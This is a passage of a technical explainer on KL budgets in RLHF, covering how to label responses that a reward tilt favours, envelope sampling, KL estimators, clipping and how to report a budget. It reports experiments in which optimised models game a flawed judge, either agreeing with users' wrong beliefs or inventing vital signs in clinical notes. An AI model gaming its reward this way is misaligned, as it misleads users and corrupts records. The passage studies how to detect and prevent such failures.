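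The main difficulty is that large values of n put nearly all the weight on a few responses. With 1,000 labels and n = 400, the weighted average is only as reliable as an ordinary average of about five labels. If one reference response in 10,000 gets a high proxy score it doesn't deserve, as in the earlier example, the labelled set will probably contain no such response, and the calculation will show no peak. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a gold reward model's scores for 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, far more true labels than people could supply. Where human labels are too costly, they suggest using a stronger but more expensive reward model, or a language model as judge.

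Reweighting reference responses shows the effect of an ideal tilt, which a model trained with RL may not match. To measure the trained model, a developer has to save checkpoints at increasing KL and have people judge fresh responses from each, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

An inequality in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers another route, from a tolerance for error to a budget. For any λ > 0,

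average error under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref exp(λ · error)]

where the error is the absolute difference between proxy and true reward. If the signed error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ_e, the same argument limits its average under the new policy to σ_e√(2K), so a developer who can tolerate an average error of 2σ_e can allow 2 nats. But the logarithmic term depends on rare large errors. If the proxy is exact on every response except the fooling one, a sample without that response gives a logarithmic term of zero for every λ, and any budget then looks safe.

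### Labelling the responses that the tilt will favour

Dandapanthula and colleagues try to solve this problem by choosing the responses to label. In their setting, a language model acts as a cheap judge and experts can label only a few outputs. The developer uses those labels to correct the judge, then optimises against the corrected version. Let h be the true reward, r the corrected judge's score and β the tilt strength. The loss, compared with optimising h directly, is at most

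(β/2) · C · Var(h − r)

The loss is the shortfall in the penalised objective when h is the reward. The variance measures the judge's remaining error on the distribution that supplied the labels. C is the largest factor by which the tilt for r, the tilt for h, or any tilt between them makes a response more likely than it was in that distribution. C is very large if the labels come from the reference policy and the tilt favours rare responses.

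Envelope sampling chooses the distribution that keeps C as small as possible in the worst case, assuming that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a set distance of the original judge. It gives each response the highest probability that any tilt meeting this assumption would give, then normalises. The result depends only on the probabilities of a model optimised against the original judge. A developer trains that model, draws outputs from it, and accepts rarer ones more readily. Experts label the accepted outputs, and the developer restarts training with the corrected judge.

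For long texts, this may amount to labelling ordinary outputs of the optimised model. If S is the largest range the judge's error may have, responses with probability far below exp(−βS) are all accepted at nearly the same rate. But Dandapanthula and colleagues found the reweighting necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad output to different degrees.

One test of the method used trivia questions in which the user first states a wrong belief. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, but because the judge rewarded agreement with the user, a tilt with β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's outputs still left the error rate above 33%. With 256 labels on envelope draws instead, the rate fell to 2.1%. Collecting labels for all 116 answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 from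 the original model.

In a second test, a model was trained to write clinical notes, with a judge that rewarded notes for recording vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labels on the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
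| Trained, labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented the damage, but training then improved quality very little. A language model stood in for physicians, and nobody can normally check the assumption that the true reward is close to the judge. The envelope also depends on β, so labels collected for one budget may not cover responses that become more likely under a larger one. Developers should therefore decide the largest budget they might use before collecting labels.

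### Estimating the divergence

The usual estimate of KL averages sampled log-ratios, and it can need many responses to be precise. For a tilt with a Gaussian reward and a KL of 10 nats, 100 responses give a standard error of 0.45 nats, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 2,000.

A popular alternative adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log-ratio, which averages to zero and makes every estimate non-negative. But Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. Suppose a policy in the three-response example answers A and B once in a million attempts each, and C otherwise. Its KL is 1.61 nats, and the plain log-ratio gives 1.61 on almost every draw. The alternative gives 0.81 on almost every draw, and the missing 0.80 comes from rare draws that each give hundreds of thousands of nats. The estimate from an ordinary sample would therefore be about half the true KL.

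An accurate estimate can still produce the wrong penalty during training. Shah and colleagues compared these two estimators by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with each estimator used either in the reward or as a loss term.

| Estimator | Where it enters | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
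| Log-ratio | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| Non-negative version | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| Non-negative version | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

The penalty in the second row has no effect on average, whatever its coefficient. The last row is the usual choice in GRPO. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the last row's gradient at each token is that of KL(π_ref‖π), whereas a budget limits KL(π‖π_ref). It also describes a third estimator, half the squared log-ratio, which has the correct gradient when used in the loss but gives the wrong value for the divergence. For a policy that always answers C, it gives 1.30 nats instead of 1.61. A developer may therefore need one estimator for training and another for reporting, and the penalty coefficient alone is not enough to determine how far a model has moved.

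Some implementations clip the log-ratio at a threshold to reduce noise. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that clipping introduces an error that more samples cannot remove. If 1% of responses have a log-ratio of 50, they contribute 0.5 nats to the average, but only 0.1 after clipping at 10. They also derive a threshold that balances this error against noise. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each and 95% confidence, that threshold would clip about 14% of the responses. Clipping this many may suit training, but it hides the extreme shifts that a reader of the budget most needs to see.

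Soft best-of-n is easier to keep within a cap. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that soft best-of-n's KL never exceeds that of the tilt it approximates. A developer can also estimate an upper limit on this KL from the selection weights alone, by averaging log n minus the weights' entropy over many sets of draws. That average exceeds the tilt's KL by at most log 2 (0.69 nats), and a numerical search suggests that the true maximum excess is nearer 0.15 nats.

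### What an average can hide

"KL per token" can refer to quite different numbers. If one response has 10 tokens, another has 1,000, and each has a total log-ratio of 10 nats, then dividing each total by its length and averaging the results gives 0.51 nats per token, while dividing the combined total by the combined length gives 0.02. A model can also lower its KL per token by writing longer responses, even while its KL per response rises.

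Averages over prompts can also hide large shifts, since a mean of 5 nats could come from 500 nats on one prompt in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues write the constraint so that it applies to every prompt, which rules this out. This is harder to enforce in training, because each prompt would need its own coefficient and KL estimate.

Tang and colleagues' error bound implies that, if every response takes the same compute, the best way to estimate the average KL is to sample one response per prompt and use as many prompts as possible. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt is best. Sampling one response per prompt is the worst way to find prompts with very high KL, though, because a single log-ratio is a poor estimate of the KL on its prompt. Eight responses to a prompt with a KL of 10 nats would give a standard error of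 about 1.6 nats under the Gaussian assumption, which is small enough to distinguish that prompt from one with a KL of 100 nats.

### What a report of a budget should state

To interpret a reported KL, a reader needs to know the reference checkpoint, the direction of the KL, the unit, the response length and the set of prompts. The report should also give the estimator, its standard error, any clipping, and how the KL varies between prompts. A useful entry might read, "KL(π‖π_ref) from the instruction-tuned model, before any resets, averaged 12 nats per response (standard error 0.2). Responses averaged 400 tokens. We estimated the KL from unclipped log-ratios on 2,000 held-out prompts, with eight responses each. It was above 30 nats on 5% of prompts and reached 90 on one."

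Developers should report whether they fixed a cap, a target or a coefficient. They should give the proxy gain and the spread of reference scores on a typical prompt, so that readers can compare the run with the frontier. They should also give the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and the highest KL at which anyone checked the true reward.
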